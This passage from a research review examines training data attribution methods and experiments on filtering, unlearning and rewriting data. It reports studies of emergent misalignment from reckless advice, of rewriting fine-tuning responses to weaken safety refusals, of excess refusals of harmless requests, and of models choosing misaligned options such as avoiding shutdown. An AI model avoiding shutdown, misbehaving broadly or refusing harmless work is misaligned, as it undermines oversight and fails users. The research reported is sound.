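Filtering reduced accuracy to about chance or below for every grammatical feature except existential "there". The filter for that feature missed about a fifth of the real cases in a hand-checked sample, and the feature seems easy to learn from the cases that remained.

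Sindlinger and colleagues then ranked the training sentences by gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, all with gradients scaled to length 1. Each score was a contrast between the correct and incorrect versions. The table shows what share of the top ten sentences had the property, for the 5.6-billion-token model:

| Property | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
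| Existential "there" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% | Below the best method |
| Negative polarity items | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% | Below the best method |
| *Wh*-islands | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% | About equal to the best |
| Reflexive pronouns | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% | 100% |

For facts, the best figures were 35% on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia, with TrackStar slightly ahead of K-FAC. Both are still far better than chance. If 100 sentences in a sample of 5 million supported a fact, an average of 0.002% of the sentences in a random top ten would support it.

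BM25's perfect result for reflexive pronouns follows from the test's design. The two versions of a query differ only in the pronoun, so every other word cancels out and BM25 searches only for "himself". The filter had also selected sentences by these pronouns, so every match counted as a success. For negative polarity items, the two versions differ in the word "not" and share "anymore", so "anymore", the word BM25 would have to match, cancels out. For facts, only the answer remains, and BM25 returns sentences that mention Poland without Warsaw. BM25 did much better on facts when it ranked sentences by the correct version alone.

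An ordinary attribution run also has no incorrect version to subtract. Without this subtraction, the influence rankings changed little for existential "there", *wh*-islands and facts. The rankings became much worse for reflexive pronouns and negative polarity items, so the figures in the table are too optimistic for a run that uses only a model's answer.

### What the other top sentences contained

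Many of the sentences that counted as failures had some connection to the query. For grammar, K-FAC's top ten often included partial matches, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for the query about "himself", or a negation without a polarity item. The successes were also narrower than the success rates alone would imply. In the largest model, 96% of the successful results for reflexive pronouns contained the same pronoun as the query, and only 3.5% contained a different one. For negative polarity items, 17% contained a different item. A method that mostly matched individual words would produce a similar pattern, so the test is weak evidence that the scores reflect grammar more generally.

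For facts in the Wikipedia model, K-FAC's top ten had this composition:

- 66% of the sentences named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both.
- 22% had no finite verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of these named a correct entity. Sindlinger and colleagues blame the scaling to length 1, which favours very short texts.
- Some contained only the wording of the relation, such as "capital of", with a different answer or with no entity at all.

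These figures overlap, since a fragment without a verb can also name an entity.

Sentences that mention only one entity may not be errors. A model can guess that someone was born in Paris because Paris is a common answer, and sentences that mention only Paris would strengthen that guess. The retraining can't rule this out, because Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences with both entities and also sentences with just one, unless that one had at least 30,000 mentions. The filtered model may have lost a fact because either kind of sentence was removed, but only sentences with both entities counted as successes.

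Other choices also affect the results. The standard test compares the total log-probabilities of the two versions. Comparing per-token averages instead changed which queries counted as learned. K-FAC's success rate rose from 30% to 46% for reflexive pronouns and fell from 51% to 28% for negative polarity items, though only eight negative polarity queries remained. The order of the three methods stayed the same. The filter for *wh*-islands found only 62% of the real cases in the hand-checked sample, and 62% of the cases it selected were correct, so filter errors probably explain some of the apparent failures and successes in that row.

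Filtering and retraining shows that a set of sentences mattered as a whole, but not that the top ten mattered more than the rest. Sindlinger and colleagues also chose properties that plausibly depend on specific examples, and their largest corpus was about a thousandth the size of the Olmo 3 mix, so their results may not carry over to larger models or to abilities that models learn from many kinds of text.

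### Chance differences between training runs

Sindlinger and colleagues trained with a single random seed for each corpus size. The full and filtered models started from the same parameters but saw their data in different orders. On Wikipedia, the filtered model got 261 facts wrong that the full model had got right, but it also got 158 right that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to the removal of competing answers. For example, without sentences about Warsaw, the model is less likely to give it as the capital of the Czech Republic. But some of the gains may be due to chance, and if so, some of the losses probably are too. Training a second model on the full corpus would show how many facts are gained and lost without filtering.

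Variation between training runs makes the effect of a single document far harder to measure than that of a whole source. Suppose that removing a document raises the query loss by 0.0001, and that the loss typically varies by 0.01 between runs on identical data. Reducing the error in the estimated effect to half the size of the effect would take about 80,000 runs with the document and 80,000 without it. If removing a whole source raises the loss by 0.01, eight runs with the source and eight without it are enough.

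Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that attribution should take this randomness into account from the start. On their view, training draws one model at random from all those that the dataset could have produced, and removing a document changes the odds. They define a document's influence as the difference between the distributions of results with and without it. There are several ways to measure this difference:

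- **Mean influence** is the change in the average result.
- **Variance influence** is the change in how much the results vary between runs.
- **Wasserstein influence** is the distance between the two distributions, measured by how far one would have to move the results of one to match the other.

Suppose every run with a certain page gives "Warsaw" a probability of 50%, while without the page half the runs give it 20% and half give it 80%. The page's mean influence is zero, but removing it changes the probability in any particular run by 30 percentage points. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a small regression problem. Removing the example with the largest Wasserstein influence moved the average only modestly but made the results much more uncertain, and a different example had the largest mean influence. With handwritten digits, they predicted which examples to remove to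 make the results vary less, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

To estimate these quantities without retraining on new data, they train several models on the full dataset, then shift each model's parameters by the change that an influence function or unrolling predicts for removing the document. They estimate the difference between the distributions by comparing the results before and after the shift.

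They also offer a new justification for influence functions. The usual derivation assumes that the training loss has a single minimum. They prove that if a run takes steadily shrinking steps and settles at any local minimum, then under certain conditions unrolling gives results that approach the influence function's, except in directions where the loss is flat. In their regression test, the correlation between the two reached about 0.9 late in training. The proof still assumes that training settles at a minimum, which pretraining usually doesn't do.

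On this view, a low correlation with leave-one-out retraining doesn't prove that influence functions fail, because the result from a single retrained model is mostly noise. Bae and colleagues argued that the correlations are low because damped influence functions estimate something other than the effect of leave-one-out retraining. Both explanations can be true, but averaging over many runs would remove only the noise, not the difference between the two quantities.

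The LDS averages over runs, so it tests only mean influence. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose versions of it for other measures of influence, and in their preliminary results the measures rank examples differently. The average may also be the wrong quantity to measure in a dispute about one released model. A newspaper that wants payment may care what its articles did to that model. A method that fixes the random seed, such as MAGIC, comes closer to measuring that effect.

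### Do different methods agree?

If several methods give similar rankings, the choice between them matters less. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets and scored 1,000 random documents per combination. They measured agreement in three ways:

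| Measure | What it compares | Within a family | Between families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational alignment | Whether the methods consider the same documents similar to each other | Generally high | Low, with exceptions |
| Functional alignment | The order of all the documents for a query | Moderate | Low |
| Cross-method predictability | Whether one method's scores predict which of two documents the other ranks higher | Up to more than 75% correct | Mostly below 65% correct |

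The pattern was stable across models. For methods from different families, predictability exceeded 65% only in pairs of a word-overlap method and an embedding model. BM25 often picked documents that shared a prompt template with the query, while gradients and embeddings more often grouped documents by the kind of answer, such as refusals.

Plain gradient similarity and influence functions had a high predictability but almost no correlation on average. Schoenegger and Roth interpret such results as agreement on the relative importance of individual documents without agreement on the whole ranking. However, one of their correlation measures, Kendall's τ, already counts how many pairs two rankings put in the same order. Their predictability test fits a separate weight for each query, and this weight can be negative, so it treats a completely reversed ranking as perfectly predictable. For a single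 query, the share of correct predictions is therefore about

(1 + |τ|) / 2

which is 80% whether τ is 0.6 or −0.6. High predictability with almost no average correlation suggests that the two methods agree on some queries and reverse each other's order on others. For someone who wants to know which documents helped, a reversed order is not agreement.

Schoenegger and Roth recommend that anyone who uses a method that needs little compute to select candidates for one that needs much more should choose both from the same family. This is another reason to be cautious about selecting documents by shared words before computing influence scores. Their models were all fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, so agreement between methods could be different on pretraining data.

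Even versions of the same method can rank documents differently. Sindlinger and colleagues compared several ways of running K-FAC and EK-FAC on their largest model, with 16 query pairs for each grammatical feature. Leaving out the eigenvalue correction hardly changed the rankings, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. But compressing the query gradients, as Grosse and colleagues had done, lowered the correlations with the other versions to between 0.20 and 0.75. The share of top-ten sentences with the right property was still at most 6 percentage points below the best version's. Two runs can therefore find relevant sentences about equally often but order the rest of the corpus differently, which matters when adding up the scores of every document in a source.

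## Removing, unlearning or rewriting high-ranked data

A ranking implies that changing the top documents will affect the queried behaviour more than changing others. Researchers test this by making a trained model unlearn the top documents, retraining without them, or retraining on rewritten versions. They do the same with random documents for comparison, because deleting or unlearning any text can change a model. Most of these experiments use fine-tuning data because repeating a pretraining run is expensive.

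### Unlearning

Matlin and colleagues, who had mapped which kinds of text support social and scientific reasoning in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, checked their scores with machine unlearning. This technique trains a finished model to predict chosen documents badly while it keeps its other abilities. At each step, their program computes one gradient on the documents to forget and another on about 23,000 documents from other topics, and moves the parameters in the direction

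g_forget / ‖g_forget‖ − g_retain / ‖g_retain‖

This unlearning method raises the loss on the chosen documents and lowers it on the rest. Dividing the gradient for each group by its length keeps either one from dominating. Training changes only a small set of parameters added to the attention layers. It stops once the model predicts the chosen documents as badly as the original model predicted shuffled versions of them. It also stops after 5,000 steps, or if accuracy on a set of general exam questions falls below 90% of its starting level.

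For each benchmark and each of the 24 topics, they unlearned the 200 documents with the highest scores and, in a separate run, 200 random documents from the same topic. With three random seeds, this gave 72 pairs of runs per benchmark:

| Benchmark | Accuracy before unlearning | Median extra loss from high-ranked documents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 80.3% | 1.6 points | 1.3 to 2.2 |
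| MMLU STEM | 59.7% | 0.20 points | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 75.2% | 0.17 points | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.4% | −0.26 points | −0.43 to −0.09 |

Matlin and colleagues call the validation partial. The result is clear for SocialIQA, weak for MMLU STEM and absent for MMLU Social Sciences. For ARC-Challenge, high-ranked documents did slightly less damage than random ones. Even for SocialIQA, the three runs for each topic are not independent, so a test on the 24 topic averages is more cautious. It still favours the high-ranked documents, but with a p-value of 0.022 instead of 0.00001.

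Accuracy on SocialIQA also drops easily under unlearning. When Matlin and colleagues unlearned documents selected for ARC-Challenge, accuracy fell on average by 0.3 points on ARC-Challenge and 1.8 points on SocialIQA. The random controls partly account for this, but if one set of documents happens to need stronger unlearning than the other, SocialIQA accuracy will also fall more for that set.

The highest-ranked topic was not always a good target for unlearning. The highest-scoring bin for both MMLU benchmarks was in the Industrial topic, but unlearning the top Industrial documents changed the intended benchmark only about a twentieth as much as it changed the other three on average. For SocialIQA, the top topic was Literature. Unlearning high-ranked Literature documents damaged SocialIQA 8.6 times as much as it changed the other benchmarks on average, and unlearning random ones raised that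 ratio to 11.6. In larger runs with 2,000 documents, unlearning documents from a single topic usually did no more damage than unlearning documents from the whole corpus.

These experiments do not test the small Literature × Customer Support bin, the most striking entry on the map. Matlin and colleagues unlearned documents by topic, not by bin. The 2,000-document runs also excluded texts shorter than 512 tokens, which probably removed most of that bin, since its documents average 245 words.

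Unlearning a document differs from never having trained on it. A model trained without 200 pages out of a billion would still predict those pages well, because it would have learned English and most of their subject matter elsewhere. Unlearning trains the model until it predicts them as poorly as shuffled text. This probably also disturbs what the model learned from similar pages, so unlearning can cause damage that leaving the pages out would not. It can also hide knowledge without removing it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* cites experiments in which unlearned behaviour came back after training on unrelated facts, and others in which unlearning damaged related knowledge.

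Unlearning, like Chang and colleagues' extra training step, favours gradient-based scores and doesn't show that the model originally learned from the documents. Given this advantage, one would expect gradient-based scores to have done better on the other three benchmarks.

### Filtering fine-tuning data

Retraining without the documents avoids these problems. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee did this for the stage that turns Olmo 3 into an assistant. They started from the 7-billion-parameter model after midtraining, a late stage of pretraining that concentrates on mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the developers' fine-tuning data.

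They studied seven behaviours: bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each one, a language model graded the answers to 100 questions. Rosser and Lee ranked the training examples in four ways:

- EK-FAC influence scores.
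- A probe, which is a simple classifier that detects the behaviour in the model's activations.
- A comparison of how fine-tuning shifted the activations on each example and on the test questions.
- A language model acting as a judge, which read every example and scored it.

For every behaviour except refusal, removing the top 10% or 25% of examples in a ranking and retraining generally did no better than removing the same number at random. One apparent success, the probe's ranking for ethical frameworks, came from a fine-tuning run that had failed to produce an assistant.

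Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid". Surprisingly, the model used the phrase as often as before even after the researchers removed 50 times that many examples. They also deleted the markers for bold text from training examples, but this did not reduce the share of answers with bold text.

A further experiment suggests why. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, and it still showed most of the behaviours, though bold formatting and the validation of feelings were less pronounced. Refusal did not increase until they added the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for it. They suspect that midtraining had already taught the model a general assistant character that includes most of these behaviours, and that almost any fine-tuning brings it out. In that case, no small set of fine-tuning examples is responsible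 for those behaviours, so even a perfect ranking could not find one.

One reader commented that the study's title was misleading, and one of the researchers agreed that the work isn't relevant to pretraining. Another reader tried a quick replication and found that removing bold text from the right examples helped, but that changing only the coding examples was not enough. In the replication, the model already used bold in 69% of its answers before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original study, so fine-tuning could account for less of the bolding. The reader warned that the replication might contain errors.

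A third commenter pointed out that Olmo's midtraining data resemble its fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee had anticipated this problem and repeated part of the study from a checkpoint saved before midtraining. Filtering worked somewhat better from that checkpoint, especially for the validation of feelings, but still not as well as they had expected.

### Where filtering worked

To check that their methods could find harmful examples at all, Rosser and Lee built a test with a known answer. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Fine-tuning on the mixture produced emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow from narrow bad data. They then removed half of the examples:

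| Examples removed by | Financial examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The judge and the probe work when the bad examples are distinct, so their failure on broad behaviours suggests that those behaviours are hard to filter out. EK-FAC's failure is harder to interpret. With 800 answers per model, the 1.8-point gap between EK-FAC and random removal could easily be due to chance. EK-FAC also removed more of the financial examples than the activation method did, yet left twice as much misbehaviour. Its poor results on the seven behaviours may therefore be due to weak scores, behaviours that no filter could remove, or both.

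The judge's instructions were to ignore topic and look for indirect signals, such as uncritical compliance, so it may have missed some examples that displayed a behaviour openly.

The comparison with random removal applies equally to pretraining. Without it, any drop after filtering looks like a success, even when deleting the same amount of random text would have the same effect. The explanation applies less well, because a model that starts from random parameters has no earlier stage from which it could have learned the behaviour. If filtering its pretraining data fails, the likelier reasons are redundant documents or poor scores. The study also gives reason for caution about rankings of fine-tuning data, since a behaviour that first appears after fine-tuning may come from pretraining.

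### Rewriting instead of deleting

Deletion can fail even if a ranking has identified the right examples to change. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared several ways of changing the same high-ranked examples. They studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They computed EK-FAC scores for the fine-tuning examples of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using 300 abstention examples as queries.

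The researchers selected the highest-ranked 2.5% and the lowest-ranked 2.5% of the fine-tuning data. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the instructions and replaced the responses with either refusals or answers. They applied the same changes to random examples and retrained each model with the data in a fixed order.

Deleting examples and doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction to the one the scores predicted. Trying other weights did not produce a steady trend. This is a poor result for influence functions, because a change in weight is exactly what the formula describes. Rewriting worked much better. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after the researchers had replaced responses with refusals to answer:

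| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Top-ranked rewritten | Bottom-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The models also abstained more often when they should have answered. For OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were correct fell from 77% to 71% when the top-ranked examples were rewritten and to 68% when the bottom-ranked ones were.

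The influence formula itself suggests why rewriting has a larger effect. Deleting an example removes its score, while rewriting also adds the score of the new version:

predicted effect of rewriting = score of new version − score of old version

If a confident answer to an unanswerable question scores −2 and a refusal to answer it scores +3, deleting the confident answer should raise abstention by 2 units, and rewriting it as a refusal should raise abstention by 5. When Luo and colleagues scored the rewritten examples on the original model, the scores rose sharply, and those of bottom-ranked examples changed from negative to positive.

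The results show that influence scores can find examples that are useful to rewrite when teaching a behaviour, but not that the original examples taught it. Many of the highest- and lowest-ranked examples were questions with no reliable answer. Learning to decline such questions should carry over to the test better than learning to decline random requests, regardless of the original responses. On OLMo2-1B, influence scores beat plain gradient similarity, TRAK and a probe for unanswerable questions, so they found something these methods missed. The comparison did not include a word-based search such as BM25.

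Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with safety refusals in OLMo2-7B. The original model scored 84.1% on HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. Deleting the top-ranked examples lowered the score to 82.5%, but deleting random ones lowered it further, to 80.6%. Replacing the responses with unsafe ones lowered it to 41.6% for top-ranked examples and 63.1% for random ones. On another test of harmful requests, replacing random responses lowered the score nearly as much as replacing top-ranked ones. Making the top-ranked responses safer improved most of the safety scores, but the model then refused too many harmless requests that sound dangerous, and its score on a test of these fell from 51.6% to 25.2%.

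Web pages rarely have a separate instruction and response, so this method doesn't transfer directly to pretraining. The nearest equivalent is to add new documents that show the desired behaviour.

### Changing pretraining data without a ranking

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested the effect of such documents without computing influence scores. The study examined whether text about AI systems affects how a model acts when a prompt casts it as an AI assistant. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web data. The second was trained on the same kind of data after a list of blocked terms had been used to replace most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining documents, with repeats of other documents. The last two were trained on ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic text about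 AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems chose misaligned actions in one model's synthetic text and aligned actions in the other's.

The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios with two options, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether the effects would generalise. These are the shares of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning:

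| Pretraining data | Scenarios with related synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The four models then went through the same fine-tuning. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with aligned examples made 9% misaligned choices, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary data. The model with misaligned examples also made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. The effect of a data source can therefore reverse before developers release a model. Adding the aligned text only near the end of pretraining gave most of the benefit. It lowered average accuracy on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

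Each condition had only one training run, and the reported error bars cover variation across prompt wordings, not across runs. The drop from 45% to 9% is probably too large to be due to chance, but the rise from 45% to 51% might be. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the ordinary model had no strong tendency either way. The filter also removed neutral and positive discussion of AI, so the experiment can't show that stories about dangerous AI caused the difference. A model might also do well on two-option questions and still act badly in longer tasks.

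Even with these limits, comparing models trained on ordinary and filtered data gives more direct evidence about a group of documents than a ranking does. The comparison measures the effect of removing the whole group, so it accounts for any redundancy between the documents. It doesn't require assumptions about curvature or adding up separate scores. But the researchers had to choose the group in advance, and the result doesn't identify which documents within it mattered. Researchers can use a ranking to search through many possible groups and choose which ones to test. Tice and colleagues propose using attribution this way to find the pretraining data that most affects alignment.

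Adding documents also measures a different effect from removing them. The large improvement from the aligned examples shows what effect new text can have, but it is little evidence of how the existing text had contributed.

Direct comparison does not always take more compute. Each of these training runs took about 20,000 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s, and Matlin and colleagues' whole study, including the unlearning, used nearly as much compute as two such runs. Repeating the comparison at the scale of Olmo 3, which was trained on more than ten times as many tokens, would take far more.

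### Judging attribution by the decisions it improves

The position paper *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, whose lead author also led the unlearning study, argues that attribution should be judged by whether it improves pretraining. A list of influential documents is useful mainly for the model that produced it. The paper therefore proposes that researchers identify what the top documents have in common and turn this into a rule for choosing new data, such as a classifier that needs no gradients. They should then compare the rule with simpler methods on a corpus that wasn't used to find it.

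The paper distinguishes five questions, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Question | Relevant evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Influence scores for a stated behaviour and a stated change to the data | Whether the same data would help in later training |
| What might explain the contribution? | Reading the documents and comparing rival explanations | Whether the model depends on the pattern that readers see |
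| Does the pattern predict new results? | Predictions tested on separate evidence | Whether changing the data has the predicted effect |
| Does changing the data help? | A controlled comparison that also measures other abilities | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the change works elsewhere |
| How does the data shape the model's computation? | A tested account of the link between data, internal representations and behaviour | Which data to choose next |

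Coalson and colleagues found that deleting high-ranked documents did little to reduce toxicity, but penalising high-scoring tokens during training did reduce it. This is good evidence that the penalty helped. However, they tested it on the same slice of web text from which they had selected the tokens, so we don't know whether the same kind of token would matter in another corpus.

The proposed comparison counts all the compute used for attribution. If a training run takes 100 units of compute and finding the rule takes 50, a rival method that needs no extra compute may use 150 units for training. The paper outlines a trial with models of about 1 billion parameters and at least three seeds per method. The rule succeeds if it improves the target ability on unseen tests without lowering accuracy on other tests by more than about half a point. By the paper's own criterion, failure for two different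 abilities would refute its position at that scale.

The paper reports no experiments, so its case for attribution depends on whether attribution can find useful properties that simpler methods miss. It acknowledges that developers may do just as well by testing data changes directly or by selecting text by how well a small model predicts it. It predicts that attribution will be worthwhile when opposite effects cancel out within a broad group, or when rival explanations lead to different rules. Rosser and Lee's results give some reason for doubt, because a language model that read the examples identified the harmful ones far better than EK-FAC did.

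The accounting is also open to dispute. If developers use a rule in ten training runs, the 50 units in the example should be spread over all ten, or 5 per run. But nobody knows in advance how long a rule will stay useful as models and corpora change.

A ranking that leads to better training decisions may still be wrong about which documents shaped the existing model. Luo and colleagues' scores helped them choose which examples to rewrite, even though deleting the same examples had no reliable effect. Someone trying to improve the next model can use such scores, but the scores don't establish what a newspaper contributed to an existing one.
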